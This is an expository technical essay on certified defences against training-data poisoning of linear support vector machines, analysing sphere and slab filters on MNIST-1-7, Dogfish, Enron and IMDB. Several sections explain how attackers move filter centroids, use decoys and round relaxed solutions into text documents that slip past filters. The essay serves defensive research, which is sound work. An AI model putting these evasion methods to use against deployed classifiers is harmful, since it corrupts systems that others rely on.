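Approximation (i), which replaces test loss with clean training loss, needs the most care. The uniform-convergence formula adds a term for the difference between the two. With δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.028·ρR for MNIST-1-7 and 0.076·ρR for Dogfish, where R is the length of the longest example vector. ρR cannot be much below 1, because no margin can exceed it and an average hinge loss under 0.1 requires an average margin of at least 0.9. Even in the best case, including the term would raise the guarantee to roughly 0.10 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.17 for Dogfish. The formula may well be too pessimistic, but the 10% figure for Dogfish still depends on the assumption that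 overfitting is small. Koh and colleagues point out that Dogfish has about as many features as training images, which might let an attacker exploit overfitting.

### Why the model fits the poison

Inequality (ii) greatly overstates the damage when the model fits the poisoned points badly. Except at small ε, the support vector machine fitted them almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining loss was on clean images. Steinhardt and colleagues think the fit was this good because any point that gets past the filter is easy to fit without making the rest of the model worse.

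The bounds support this explanation. U(θ) includes ε times the largest loss of any feasible point, so a value of 0.07 at ε = 0.3 means that this largest loss is at most 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. For Dogfish it is at most about 0.33. A point with a hinge loss below 1 is on the correct side of the boundary. So for each dataset, some linear classifier has a low loss on the clean images and correctly classifies every point an attacker could get past the filter.

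At small ε, the defender gains little by fitting the poison. Suppose that fitting it would cut its average loss from 1 to 0 but raise the average loss on clean data by 0.03. With ε = 0.01, fitting the poison would remove 0.01 from the total loss but add 0.03, so the model that minimises total loss does not fit it. The attack then raises the training loss by 0.01 without making the predictions worse. With ε = 0.3, fitting the poison lowers the total loss by 0.3, which far outweighs the 0.03 increase, so the model fits it. The clean loss rises by 0.03, and adding more poison would not raise it further.

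Koh and colleagues identify the first case as a weakness of this kind of attack when the attacker can add only a small amount of poisoned data. Points with a very high loss add a lot to the total training loss, but the model can leave them unfitted and still classify clean data well.

### Why the attack gathers at one point

The algorithm could place the poisoned points anywhere in F. In the MNIST-1-7 attack that Steinhardt and colleagues plotted, most of these points ended up close to a single point on the boundary of F, and all had the negative label. The researchers add that an attack need not always use only one label.

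The quadratic program's worst point must be on the boundary of F, because from any point strictly inside F the attacker can move further in the direction that lowers the margin. For a given θ there is usually only one such point, because the surface of the sphere is curved. As θ stabilises over the rounds, the worst point does too, and the algorithm keeps adding near-copies of it.

Concentrating the poison like this does not weaken the attack. Each poisoned point with a margin below 1 contributes −y·x to the gradient, so replacing several such points that share a label with the same number of copies of their average leaves the trained model unchanged. The average also passes the filter, because the sphere and the slab are convex. Koh and colleagues prove more generally that, for support vector machines with a fixed, convex filter, an attack with at most one distinct point per label can produce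 any model that another attack can, using no more poison. Their proof allows fractional copies. A defender could delete repeated examples, but Koh and colleagues note that adding a little random noise would make the copies distinct.

### The two baseline attacks

Steinhardt and colleagues compared the candidate attack with two simpler ones. Both gave a clearly lower test loss, test error and training loss.

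The label-flip baseline copies clean training images, gives them the opposite label, and keeps only the copies that pass the filter. Very few useful images remain. The bounds imply that some classifier with a low clean loss agrees with the label of every feasible point. If a 1 relabelled as a 7 passes the filter, this classifier must mistake the original image for a 7, which it can't do often without raising its clean loss too much. At ε = 0.3, the bound of 0.07 implies that at most about 3.5% of MNIST-1-7 training images can pass with the wrong label, and the bound of 0.10 implies at most about 5% for Dogfish. The attacker can make many copies of these images but cannot move them to a more harmful position. Koh and colleagues later tried flipped copies of test images and found them much weaker than attacks that control the features.

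The gradient baseline does move its points, using a method that goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). It starts from a mislabelled example, finds the small change to its features that would most increase the loss on held-out data, makes that change, retrains the model and repeats. Without a filter, a single poisoned point raised the error in that paper from 2–5% to 15–20% on pairs of MNIST digits, including 7 against 1. The classifier had only 100 training images, though, so the filter is not the only reason 3,902 points do so much less harm to MNIST-1-7.

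Test loss is not a convex function of a poisoned point's position, so the gradient method can stop at a local optimum. Steinhardt and colleagues think this happened in their experiments. An earlier paper by Mei and Zhu had described the objective of a similar attack as convex, but Mei and Zhu told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was a mistake. According to Koh and colleagues, the hinge loss also makes the gradient unreliable for deciding where to move the point. The method uses the second derivative of the loss to predict how the trained model will respond when a point moves, and for the hinge loss this derivative is zero almost everywhere. The candidate attack avoids both problems by using training loss as its objective and solving a convex program for each point.

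A designer who tested the filter with only these two baselines would have underestimated the worst case. The gap between the baselines' results and U* would also have made the bound look loose, when the attacks were actually weak.

### Limits of the experiments

The quadratic program lets x be any vector of real numbers, but valid MNIST pixels have a brightness between 0 and 1. Steinhardt and colleagues say they ignored such limits for simplicity. Adding them would shrink F, so the upper bound remains valid but may be higher than necessary. The candidate attack is more doubtful because its points may not be valid images. The close match between the two bounds therefore holds for attackers who can submit arbitrary vectors, and attackers limited to valid images might do less damage than it suggests.

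The same is true of Dogfish, where a real attacker would submit photographs, not lists of 2,048 features. There may be no photograph that produces the features the attack requires. The certificate also treats Inception v3 as fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who poisoned that network's training data.

Both tasks are easy. A straight boundary separates the 1s from the 7s with very few errors, and Koh and Liang chose dogs and fish because the two classes contrast strongly. Low bounds on these two datasets give little reason to expect low bounds on harder datasets or on problems with many classes.

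Dogfish also illustrates how an average can hide harm to individual predictions. Koh and Liang attacked its test images one at a time, each time making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training photographs. They reversed the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. The certificate does not cover this attack, because the attack alters existing examples, but even if it did, a limit on average loss would not rule out the reversal of an individual prediction.

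These results apply to an oracle filter. If the defender estimates the centroids from the poisoned training set, the 7% limit for MNIST-1-7 no longer holds at ε = 0.3.

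## What changes when the attacker can move the filter

A defender with no trustworthy data has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned training set. Each poisoned point then adds to the training loss and also shifts the filter's boundary, which changes which other points get through. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their image experiments with this data-dependent filter. With 30% poison, test error had stayed at or below 4% under the oracle filter, but it reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 under the data-dependent one.

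### How poison turns the slab

Let p_y be the fraction of clean examples with label y, and suppose the attacker gives all the poison this label. The estimated centroid is then a weighted average of the clean centroid μ_y and the average poisoned point x̄:

μ̂_y = (p_y·μ_y + ε·x̄)/(p_y + ε)

Rearranging gives μ̂_y − μ_y = (ε/p_y)·(x̄ − μ̂_y). If every poisoned point passes the sphere defence, x̄ lies within r_y of μ̂_y, so the centroid can move by at most ε·r_y/p_y. With two classes of equal size, the limit is 6% of the radius at ε = 0.03 and 60% at ε = 0.3.

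The slab defence measures a point's displacement along the line between the two estimated centroids. If the attacker pushes one centroid sideways, this line turns and the slab turns with it. Pushing one centroid towards the other also weakens the defence. A point's slab score is its displacement multiplied by the distance between the centroids, so the score shrinks while the threshold s_y stays the same.

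The earlier example has centroids (2, 0) and (−2, 0), half the clean examples at each, a slab threshold of 4 and weights of length at most 1. Now the sphere radius is 6. A radius larger than the gap between the classes is common in high-dimensional data, where many features each add a little to a point's distance from its centroid. The oracle certificate is still 0, because the model (1, 0) has zero loss on every point the slab allows. An attacker with ε = 0.3 places all the poison at (−6, 3) with the label +1.

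| | True filter | Filter after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive centroid | (2, 0) | (−1, 1.125) |
| Displacement from negative to positive centroid | (4, 0) | (1, 1.125) |
| Distance of (−6, 3) from the positive centroid, limit 6 | 8.54 | 5.34 |
| Slab score of (−6, 3), limit 4 | 32 | 2.89 |

The slab has turned by 48 degrees, and the poison passes both tests even though it lies well beyond the centroid of the negative class. The clean examples also pass, so the filter removes nothing. Training on all the data gives a model with weights of about (0.31, 0.95), and the average hinge loss on clean data rises from 0 to 0.38. The model still classifies both centroids correctly, but its boundary is only 18 degrees from the line joining them, so in a real dataset many examples scattered around the centroids would fall on the wrong side.

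With ε = 0.03, the same attacker could move the centroid by at most 0.36 and turn the slab by about 5 degrees.

### Poison as a probability distribution

When the attacker can move the filter, the best response to a given model θ may be to use some poisoned points to move the centroids and others to increase the loss, instead of putting them all at one location as with a fixed filter. The inner maximisation must therefore be over the whole poisoned set at once.

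Steinhardt and colleagues make this easier by treating the poison as a probability distribution π over labelled points. A set of εn points corresponds to a distribution with weight 1/(εn) on each, and the relaxation allows any other weights too. The upper bound becomes

Ũ(θ) = (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over π of E_π[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where E_π is the average under π, and π may put weight only on points that pass the filter F(π) that π itself produces.

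The optimal π needs at most four points, two in each class. Of each pair, one is a support vector, which here means its margin is below 1 and its loss is therefore positive. The other is a non-support vector, with a margin of at least 1 and no loss, which the attacker uses only to move the centroid.

To see why four points are enough, suppose π contains two different positive support vectors, and the attacker replaces them with their weighted average, giving it their combined weight. The positive centroid doesn't change, so neither does the filter. The new point passes because the sphere and the slab are convex when the centroids are fixed. The average loss also stays the same, because the hinge loss is linear when the margin is below 1. Two non-support vectors in the same class can be merged in the same way, because the average of two margins of at least 1 is also at least 1, so the loss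 stays at zero. Merging a support vector with a non-support vector could lower the loss, so this argument only reduces π to two points per class.

### The semidefinite program

The attacker's problem is now to choose four locations and four weights. On MNIST-1-7, each location has 784 coordinates. But with the weights held fixed, the losses and the filter constraints depend only on inner products among seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean centroids and θ. For example, the sphere constraint

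⟨x − μ̂_y, x − μ̂_y⟩ ≤ r_y²

expands into a sum of such products, because μ̂_y is itself a weighted sum of attack points and a clean centroid.

Steinhardt and colleagues therefore optimise over the 7×7 matrix of inner products instead of the points. The matrix is symmetric, so it has 28 distinct entries. Six of these involve only the centroids and θ and are already known, which leaves 22 unknowns whether the data have 784 features or 2,048. The objective and the constraints are linear in these entries. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, since a symmetric matrix contains the inner products of actual vectors exactly when it meets this condition. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well at this size.

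If the data have at least seven features, the solution can be converted back into attack points, because seven vectors in any arrangement fit in seven dimensions. The program therefore finds the true optimum over real-valued points for given weights.

The weights are harder to handle because they multiply the inner products, so treating them as unknowns would make the constraints non-linear. Since the four weights add up to 1, only three can vary freely. Steinhardt and colleagues draw many sets of weights at random, solve a semidefinite program for each and keep the highest loss.

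### What is left of the certificate

Letting the attacker choose last still gives an upper bound, because this holds for any set of permitted attacks. Allowing arbitrary distributions only adds to the attacker's options, so it cannot make the bound too low. Ũ is still convex in θ because it is a maximum of convex functions. If the inner maximisation were exact, Ũ(θ) would be a valid bound for every θ, under the same conditions as U(θ).

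Random sampling breaks this guarantee. The largest value found in a finite number of draws can be below the true maximum but never above it, so each computed value of Ũ may be too low. The algorithm keeps the smallest value over all rounds, so a single underestimate can make the final bound too low. A finer search would reduce this risk, but a strict certificate would also need a limit on how much the loss can rise between sampled sets of weights. The published method has no such limit, so its result is best read as an estimate of an upper bound.

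The proof that the upper and lower bounds meet fails for a different reason: the set of feasible distributions is not convex. In the example, all the poison can sit at (−6, 3), and by symmetry it can all sit at (−6, −3). If the attacker puts half at each point, the sideways shifts cancel and the positive centroid moves to (−1, 0). The slab is no longer tilted, both points have a score of 5, and the filter removes them. The average of these two feasible distributions is therefore infeasible.

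Proposition 1 depends on such averages because its candidate attack pools the points from every round. Steinhardt and colleagues instead sample εn points from each round's distribution separately and keep the most damaging set. Each of these attacks is the best response to one model, but the defender retrains after seeing it. More rounds may improve the attack, but its loss is not guaranteed to reach the bound.

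The bound also does not cover attacks that use decoys, because it requires all the poison to pass the filter. A decoy is a poisoned point that the attacker expects the filter to delete. It has no effect against a fixed filter, but it shifts the centroid used by a data-dependent filter before it is deleted. With 500 clean positive examples, one decoy 5,010 units away moves the positive centroid by 10 units, and the remaining poison can gather around the new position. A defender can limit this shift by first discarding impossible values, such as pixels outside the range from 0 to 1.

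Approximation (iii) is weaker here too, since a slab that has turned may remove clean examples that the original slab would have kept.

### Results with much and little poison

None of these problems affects the attack results, which come from training on actual poisoned sets.

| | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| Test error without poison | 1% | 1% |
| Test error with 30% poison | 40% | 22% |
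| Test hinge loss without poison | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Test hinge loss with 30% poison | 0.69 | 0.59 |

On MNIST-1-7, a 40% error is about 865 of the 2,163 test images, ten times as many as under any attack against the oracle. This attack places nearly all its poison at a single point, far outside the feasible set that the clean data would have produced. As in the example, the poison shifts a centroid and turns the slab, and the sphere alone is too weak to stop it. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that data-dependent filters are both more vulnerable and harder to analyse.

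With 5% poison or less, the highest training loss they computed for MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, and the result for Dogfish was similar. They call the dataset safe in this range. That seems a little generous, since a loss of 0.12 allows an error rate of up to 12%, compared with 7% for the oracle filter against six times as much poison. The sampling problem also applies to this figure.

How far a centroid can move also depends on class balance. Steinhardt and colleagues used the Enron email corpus for some of their text experiments, and about 30% of its emails are spam. An attacker who labels 3% poison as spam could therefore move the spam centroid by up to 10% of the sphere's radius, compared with 6% if the classes were equal in size. Both figures are far below the 60% possible with 30% poison and equal classes, so estimating the centroids from poisoned data should matter much less at 3%.

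### Estimating the centroids robustly

An obvious remedy is to replace the ordinary average with an estimate that poison cannot move far. If each estimated centroid is guaranteed to lie within Δ of the true one, the analysis for fixed filters becomes available again. Any point that passes the sphere lies within r_y + Δ of the true centroid. Its slab score, measured with the true centroids, is at most

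s_y + 2Δ·r_y + Δ·‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

These two limits define a larger feasible set that does not depend on the poison, and U* for that set is a valid upper bound. In the example with radius 6, setting Δ = 0.1 raises the slab threshold from 4 to 5.6. The model (1, 0) then has a worst-case loss of 0.4, and with ε = 0.1 the certificate rises from 0 to 0.04.

A small Δ is hard to obtain in high dimensions. If each of 784 features has variance 1, a typical clean point lies about 28 from its centroid, so the sphere's radius must be at least that large. With 3% poison and equal classes, the attacker can shift the centroid by up to 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7, and this shift grows with the square root of the number of features. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) calls the 2017 filter brittle in high dimensions for this kind of reason.

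Newer estimators detect coordinated poison by checking the variance, because points that all pull the mean in one direction also spread the data out in that direction. If a fraction q of the retained points is poisoned and the variance in every direction is at most V, the poison can shift their mean by at most √(qV/(1 − q)). In the same example with V = 1, this limit is about 0.25, regardless of the number of features. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) uses this idea to build a filter. If the largest variance is close to what clean data should have, the algorithm returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it deletes extreme points along the direction of largest variance and checks again.

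A designer with clean data could measure the variance and use inequalities of this type to calculate a Δ, also allowing for the clean points that the filter deletes. The resulting certificate might still be poor. For example, with Δ = 0.25 and a radius of 28, the term 2Δ·r_y adds 14 to the slab threshold. If the centroids are 4 apart, points can then move another 3.5 towards the opposite class, nearly the whole distance between the centroids.

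In deployment the clean variance is unknown, but these methods need an upper bound on it in advance, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes. The covariance can be estimated robustly, but only under assumptions about higher moments of the data. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) give algorithms that adapt to some of these unknown properties. When the covariance Σ is unknown, the algorithms' error is of order √(ε‖Σ‖) plus a sampling term, where ε is the fraction of corrupted points in the whole sample and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction.

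The proof's constants, which "of order" leaves out, make the guaranteed radius more than 5,000 times the average sampling error of a clean mean. For a class of 6,500 images, about the size of each class in MNIST-1-7, that radius is roughly 60 times the distance of a typical image from its centroid. A certificate needs small constants, even though a proof about rates does not. The analysis also requires the trimmed fraction to be below one third. If an attacker adds 30% poison and gives it all one label, the poison makes up 37.5% of that class, so the theorem does not cover the attack that broke MNIST-1-7.

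Robust estimators do much better in practice than these constants suggest. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson (2025) tested them with few examples relative to the number of features, as in Dogfish. On Gaussian data with known covariance, modified versions of the estimators typically had errors close to that of the sample mean computed on clean data.

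*Sever* applies the same idea to the classifier itself and filters without using centroids. The defender trains a model, computes the gradient of each example's loss, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. The defender then deletes the examples furthest out in that direction, retrains, and repeats. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for convex losses the excess test loss is of order σ√ε times the radius of the set of permitted models, if the optimiser is accurate and the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, but it holds with probability 9/10 and has an unspecified constant. Their theorem for the hinge loss under weaker conditions gives an excess of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.03, ε^(1/4) is 0.42 before any constant is applied.

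Diakonikolas and colleagues tested *Sever* on Enron, where the clean error is 3%, using attacks generated with the algorithm of Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, the worst error under *Sever* was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the other defences. With 3% poison, the worst error under *Sever* reached 13.53% after two rounds of deletion. Some poisoned emails had been classified correctly at first, which gave them a gradient of zero, so *Sever* could not detect them until other poison had been removed. A third round reduced the error on the six worst attacks to 7.4% or less. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack settings to find the worst case for *Sever*, but Koh's algorithm was designed to evade other filters, so an attack designed to evade the gradient test might do more damage.

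## Text data: integer programs, relaxation and randomised rounding

The image experiments allowed any list of real numbers as a training example. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested a spam filter and a sentiment classifier that use bag-of-words features, in which each feature counts how often one vocabulary word appears in a document, regardless of word order. An email can't contain "refund" 0.1 times, so an attacker who has to submit actual text can only add examples with whole-number counts.

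### The integer program

With word counts, the search for the worst feasible point with label y becomes

minimise y·θᵀx

subject to ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y, |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y and every x_j ∈ {0, 1, 2, …}

This is an integer quadratic program, because the sphere constraint is quadratic and the unknowns must be whole numbers. The filter is again the oracle version, so F is fixed and U is still convex in θ; only the inner search becomes harder.

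For images, the worst point lay in a known plane, so the number of features hardly mattered. Text features are word counts, and points with whole-number coordinates almost never lie in that plane, so the solver has to choose a count for every word. Even if each word could appear at most once, a vocabulary of 5,000 words would allow 2^5000 documents.

Integer solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking every possible document. The solver first ignores the whole-number constraint. If the solution gives some word a count of 0.4, the solver splits the problem in two, one version with a count of 0 and another with a count of at least 1, and solves each in the same way. It drops a branch if the fractional optimum there does less harm than the most harmful whole-number document found so far. In bad cases the number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of words, and the solver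 has to stop early.

A solver that stops early returns the loss of the best document it has found and an upper bound on the loss in the branches it has not ruled out. If these are 2.4 and 3.1, an attacker can use the document with a loss of 2.4, but a valid certificate must use 3.1. At ε = 0.03, using the higher value raises U by only 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021.

The regret argument behind Proposition 1 extends to this case. Let δ_t be the difference in round t between the worst loss assumed in U and the loss of the document that actually goes into the attack. Then

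U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn) + ε·(average of δ_t)

where A is the training loss that the attack causes. With an exact solver, every δ_t is zero and Proposition 1 applies just as it did to images. Its proof never needs F to be convex, since the candidate attack only pools points that are already in F. Whole-number counts therefore don't separate the two bounds by themselves. The bounds separate when the certificate allows for points much more harmful than any document the attacker can find. At ε = 0.03, the δ_t would have to average 10 units of hinge loss to add 0.3 to the gap. That is a lot, but fractional documents can produce it.

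### Documents with a tenth of every word

The easiest way to keep a valid upper bound is to drop the whole-number constraint and require only that word counts are not negative. This larger set still contains every real document that passes the filter, so the maximum loss cannot fall. The relaxed problem is again a convex quadratic program that ordinary solvers can handle, but its solutions usually have fractional counts and so do not correspond to real documents.

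Suppose a model gives 10,000 words the same harmful weight, the class centroid is at zero and the sphere has radius 10. The relaxed attacker gives each word a count of 0.1. The squared distance from the centroid is then 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, so the point lies exactly on the sphere, and its counts add up to 1,000.

A real document can contain only 100 of these words, because each word that appears once adds 1 to the squared distance and the limit is 100. Repeating words doesn't help, because using one word twice adds 4, while using two words once each adds 2. If every word has a weight of 0.02 against the document's label, the real document has a margin of −2 and a loss of 3. The relaxed document has a margin of −20 and a loss of 21, so the integrality gap is 18.

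The sphere limits the sum of the squared counts, so small fractional counts add very little to it. Ten words with a count of 0.1 each do as much harm as one full occurrence but add only 0.1 to the squared distance. In general, with d equally harmful words and a radius r, the relaxation allows a total count of r√d, while a real document can hold at most r² words.

| Equally harmful words | Relaxed total, radius 10 | Most words in a real document |
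|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 100 |

If the model relies on only 100 words, there is no gap. The gap grows as the model spreads its weight over more words than one document can hold, which a classifier with tens of thousands of word features may do. Even when the weights are unequal, the relaxed solution with a centroid at zero gives each harmful word a count in proportion to its weight, so the document still contains a little of every harmful word.

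### What the gap does to a certificate

The defender chooses θ to make U small, and might avoid models that fractional documents can exploit. A slightly larger example shows how much this helps. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words that appear only in positive reviews and 10,000 that appear only in negative ones. Half the clean reviews are positive, and each review contains 50 different words from its class's list. All the words on a list are equally common. Each word then appears in 0.5% of its class's reviews, so both centroids are close to zero, and we treat them as zero. The defender uses only the sphere defence, again with radius 10.

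Let the model give each positive word the weight w and each negative word −w. A clean review has a margin of 50w. A poisoned review that contains T negative words and carries a positive label has a loss of 1 + wT. The upper bound is therefore

U = max(0, 1 − 50w) + ε(1 + wT)

with T = 100 for real documents and T = 1,000 for relaxed ones. By symmetry, no less regular choice of weights gives a lower value. The lowest values of U are as follows, provided that the cap on the length of θ is at least 2.83.

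| Poisoned fraction | U, real documents | U, relaxed documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 6% | 0.18 | 1.06 |

In the first two rows, the best weight is 0.02 in both columns, just enough to bring the clean loss to zero, so all of U comes from the poison term. The relaxed certificate is seven times too high. In the last row, fractional documents have become so harmful that the defender does best to set every weight to zero, and the model learns nothing. No set of real documents can force the training loss above 0.18, but a designer who saw a bound of 1.06 could easily conclude that 6% poison might destroy the classifier.

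A slab would narrow the gap in this example, because all the harmful words lie along the line between the two centroids. In real text, the attacker can use thousands of other directions.

### The Enron and IMDB experiments

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their text experiments on the Enron corpus, for spam detection, and on IMDB, for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They again used a linear support vector machine as the classifier.

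| | Enron | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training documents | 4,137 | 25,000 |
| Distinct words | about 5,100 | 89,527 |
| Test error without poison | 3% | 12% |
| Poisoned documents at ε = 0.03 | 124 | 750 |
| Source of whole-number attack points | approximate integer solver | relaxed solution, then randomised rounding |

At 3% poison, the algorithm must solve one integer program per label in each of 124 rounds for Enron, or 248 in all. The solver could solve these approximately. IMDB requires 1,500 programs, each with 89,527 unknown counts, and the solver could not handle programs of this size even approximately. The researchers therefore solved the relaxed problem and rounded the fractional points to get documents.

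The IMDB attack raised test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though all the poison had to pass a filter that used the true centroids. On the standard test set of 25,000 reviews, this is about 5,750 errors instead of 3,000, or between three and four more errors per fake review, of which there were 750. On the image datasets, 30% poison had left the error at 4% or below.

A reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues objected to describing this as a property of the dataset, since the attack targets one particular model and another might resist it better. The objection is fair, because the 23% figure is for a linear support vector machine behind this filter. That combination is still vulnerable, since anyone who adds those reviews to the training set will get the damaged classifier.

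A rough solver or a rounding heuristic may produce a weak attack, but the loss from that attack is still a valid lower bound on M as long as its documents could actually exist and pass the filter.

On both text datasets, the upper bound is far above the loss that the attack causes. This may be partly because the bound allows for impossible documents and partly because the attack misses the most harmful real ones. On Enron, the integer solver may have stopped before finding the worst document, and on IMDB, rounding introduced errors. The attacks were not the strongest possible, since Koh and colleagues later reached 24% error on Enron and 29% on IMDB with the same 3% of poison.

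### Rounding and the sphere

Randomised rounding rounds each word's count separately. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, so its average is still 2.3. Every poisoned document gets its own random draws, so a fractional point that the attack uses 750 times becomes 750 different documents whose average is close to that point.

Under a fixed model, randomised rounding does not make the poison less harmful on average. The margin is a weighted sum of the word counts, so rounding leaves its average unchanged. Because the hinge loss is convex, random variation around that average cannot lower the average loss. The difficulty is getting the rounded documents through the filter.

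In the example with 10,000 equally harmful words, the relaxed point has a count of 0.1 for each word. Rounding turns each count into 1 with probability 0.1, so the rounded document has about 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 30. Its distance from the centroid is about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, more than three times the radius. To fall within the radius, a document must have 100 words or fewer, which is 30 standard deviations below the average, so the sphere defence removes essentially all of the poison.

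Koh and colleagues trace the problem to Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Distance from the centroid is a convex function. Write x̂ for the rounded point. Since the average of x̂ is x,

E‖x̂ − μ_y‖ ≥ ‖x − μ_y‖

The squared distance shows how large the effect is. If p_j is the fractional part of x_j, rounding that coordinate adds a variance of p_j(1 − p_j), and so

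E‖x̂ − μ_y‖² = ‖x − μ_y‖² + Σ p_j(1 − p_j)

In the example, the sum on the right is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900, which raises the squared distance from 100 to 1,000. The same step would barely change the distance for images. MNIST pixels have 256 brightness levels, spaced 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding all 784 pixels to valid levels adds at most 784/(4 × 255²), or about 0.003, to the average squared distance.

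According to Koh and colleagues, the 2017 attack handled this by using a smaller radius in the relaxed problem, so that the rounded point might still pass the real filter. In the example, the attacker would have to reduce the radius from 10 to 1. The relaxed point then has a count of 0.01 for each word and rounds to a document of about 100 words, and roughly half of these documents pass the filter. Aiming for 80 words would get nearly all of them through but do a fifth less harm.

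A stricter radius works well here because many words are harmful. If the model had only one extremely harmful word, the worst real document would repeat it ten times, while a radius of 1 would allow it only once. How much to reduce the radius depends on θ, which changes from round to round, and Koh and colleagues point out that a conservative radius limits the attacker's options and weakens the attack. The designer also can't use the stricter radius to compute the upper bound, because it excludes documents that the real filter accepts.

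Rounding also spreads poisoned points apart. Two documents rounded from the same point with counts of 0.01 have about 100 words each but share only one on average. They are about 14 apart, farther from each other than either is from the centroid. This doesn't affect the sphere or the slab, which never compare poisoned points with each other, but it matters against a filter that removes points far from their nearest neighbours. Koh and colleagues therefore generate fewer rounded documents and include each one two or three times, which keeps the total amount of poison the same.

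### A constraint that anticipates rounding

Instead of guessing a stricter radius, Koh and colleagues constrain the average squared distance that a point will have after rounding. For this they need the average of x̂_j². If x_j lies between the whole numbers k and k + 1, it rounds up with probability x_j − k and down with probability k + 1 − x_j, so the average is

(x_j − k)(k + 1)² + (k + 1 − x_j)k² = (2k + 1)x_j − k(k + 1)

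Between neighbouring whole numbers this is a straight line that joins k² to (k + 1)². Placed end to end, the lines form a function f, which is also the maximum of all of them:

f(x) = max over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1)

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| f(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

At whole numbers, f(x) equals x². Between them it is larger by p(1 − p), where p is the fractional part of x. The difference is never more than 0.25, but it matters greatly for small counts: at x = 0.1, f is ten times x². The modified sphere constraint replaces each square with f:

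Σ f(x_j) − 2⟨x, μ_y⟩ + ‖μ_y‖² ≤ r_y²

A solver can treat this as a set of linear constraints. For each word, it adds a variable t_j, requires t_j to be at least (2k + 1)x_j − k(k + 1) for every k, and replaces f(x_j) with t_j in the sum. Koh and colleagues use only M of these lower bounds for each word, where M is the highest count of that word in the dataset. This reproduces f exactly for counts up to M but understates it for higher counts, which makes the constraint slightly too lenient.

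In the example with 10,000 words, the constraint removes the entire advantage of fractional counts. The line for k = 0 is x, so f(x) is never less than x. With a centroid at zero, the sum of the counts therefore cannot exceed the sum of the f(x_j), which is at most 100. The relaxed total falls from 1,000 to 100, which is also the maximum for a real document.

An example with unequal weights shows what the solutions look like. Three words have harmful weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the centroid is at zero and the radius is 3, so the squared distance can be at most 9.

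| Constraint | Worst point | Harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sphere, fractions allowed | (2.65, 1.33, 0.44) | 2.03 | 3.03 |
| Sphere with f, fractions allowed | (2.8, 1, 0) | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| Whole numbers only | (2, 2, 1) | 1.90 | 2.90 |

Under the constraint with f, the first occurrence of a word adds 1 to the total, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. The attacker repeatedly adds the occurrence that does the most harm per unit of this total, until the total reaches the limit of 9. Here that happens four fifths of the way through the third occurrence of the most harmful word, so that word has a count of 2.8 and every other count is a whole number.

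In general, with the modified sphere alone, there is always a worst point with at most one fractional count. If two words had fractional counts, the attacker could trade a little of one for a little of the other at a fixed rate without using more of the budget. One direction of this trade would do at least as much harm, and the attacker could continue in it until one of the counts reached a whole number. Koh and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that the linear constraints tended to produce nearly whole-number solutions, so rounding changed them less.

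The constraint limits only the average squared distance, though. In the three-word case, randomised rounding turns 2.8 into 3 with probability 0.8, giving the document (3, 1, 0), which has a squared distance of 10 and fails the filter. Otherwise it gives (2, 1, 0), which has a squared distance of 5 and passes. The average, weighted by probability, is exactly 9. When many counts are fractional, the squared distances of the rounded documents cluster more closely around their average, but some documents will still fall outside the sphere. An attacker can test each document before submitting it and round again if it fails.

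### The same constraint as an upper bound

Koh and colleagues introduced this constraint to build better attacks, but it would also improve the certificate. Since f(x) equals x² at every whole number, a real document satisfies the modified constraint exactly when it satisfies the original one. Everywhere else f(x) is larger than x², so the constraint excludes many fractional points that the ordinary relaxation allows. The largest loss under the modified constraint therefore lies between the largest loss of any real document and the largest loss in the ordinary relaxation. Using it in U gives a bound that is still valid and never looser. Cutting off the list of lines at M also keeps the bound valid, because it only loosens the constraint.

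In the example with 20,000 words, the certificate at 3% poison would fall from 0.63 to 0.09, the value for real documents.

For the sphere defence, the remaining error is small for any θ. Start from a worst point with at most one fractional count, and round that count in whichever direction does not increase the squared distance. The result is a real document that passes the filter, and its loss is lower by less than the weight of a single word. The modified bound therefore satisfies

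U_f(θ) − U(θ) ≤ ε · max over j of |θ_j|

where U(θ) uses the true worst document and U_f(θ) uses the modified constraint. In the 20,000-word example at 3% poison, the right-hand side is 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.0006.

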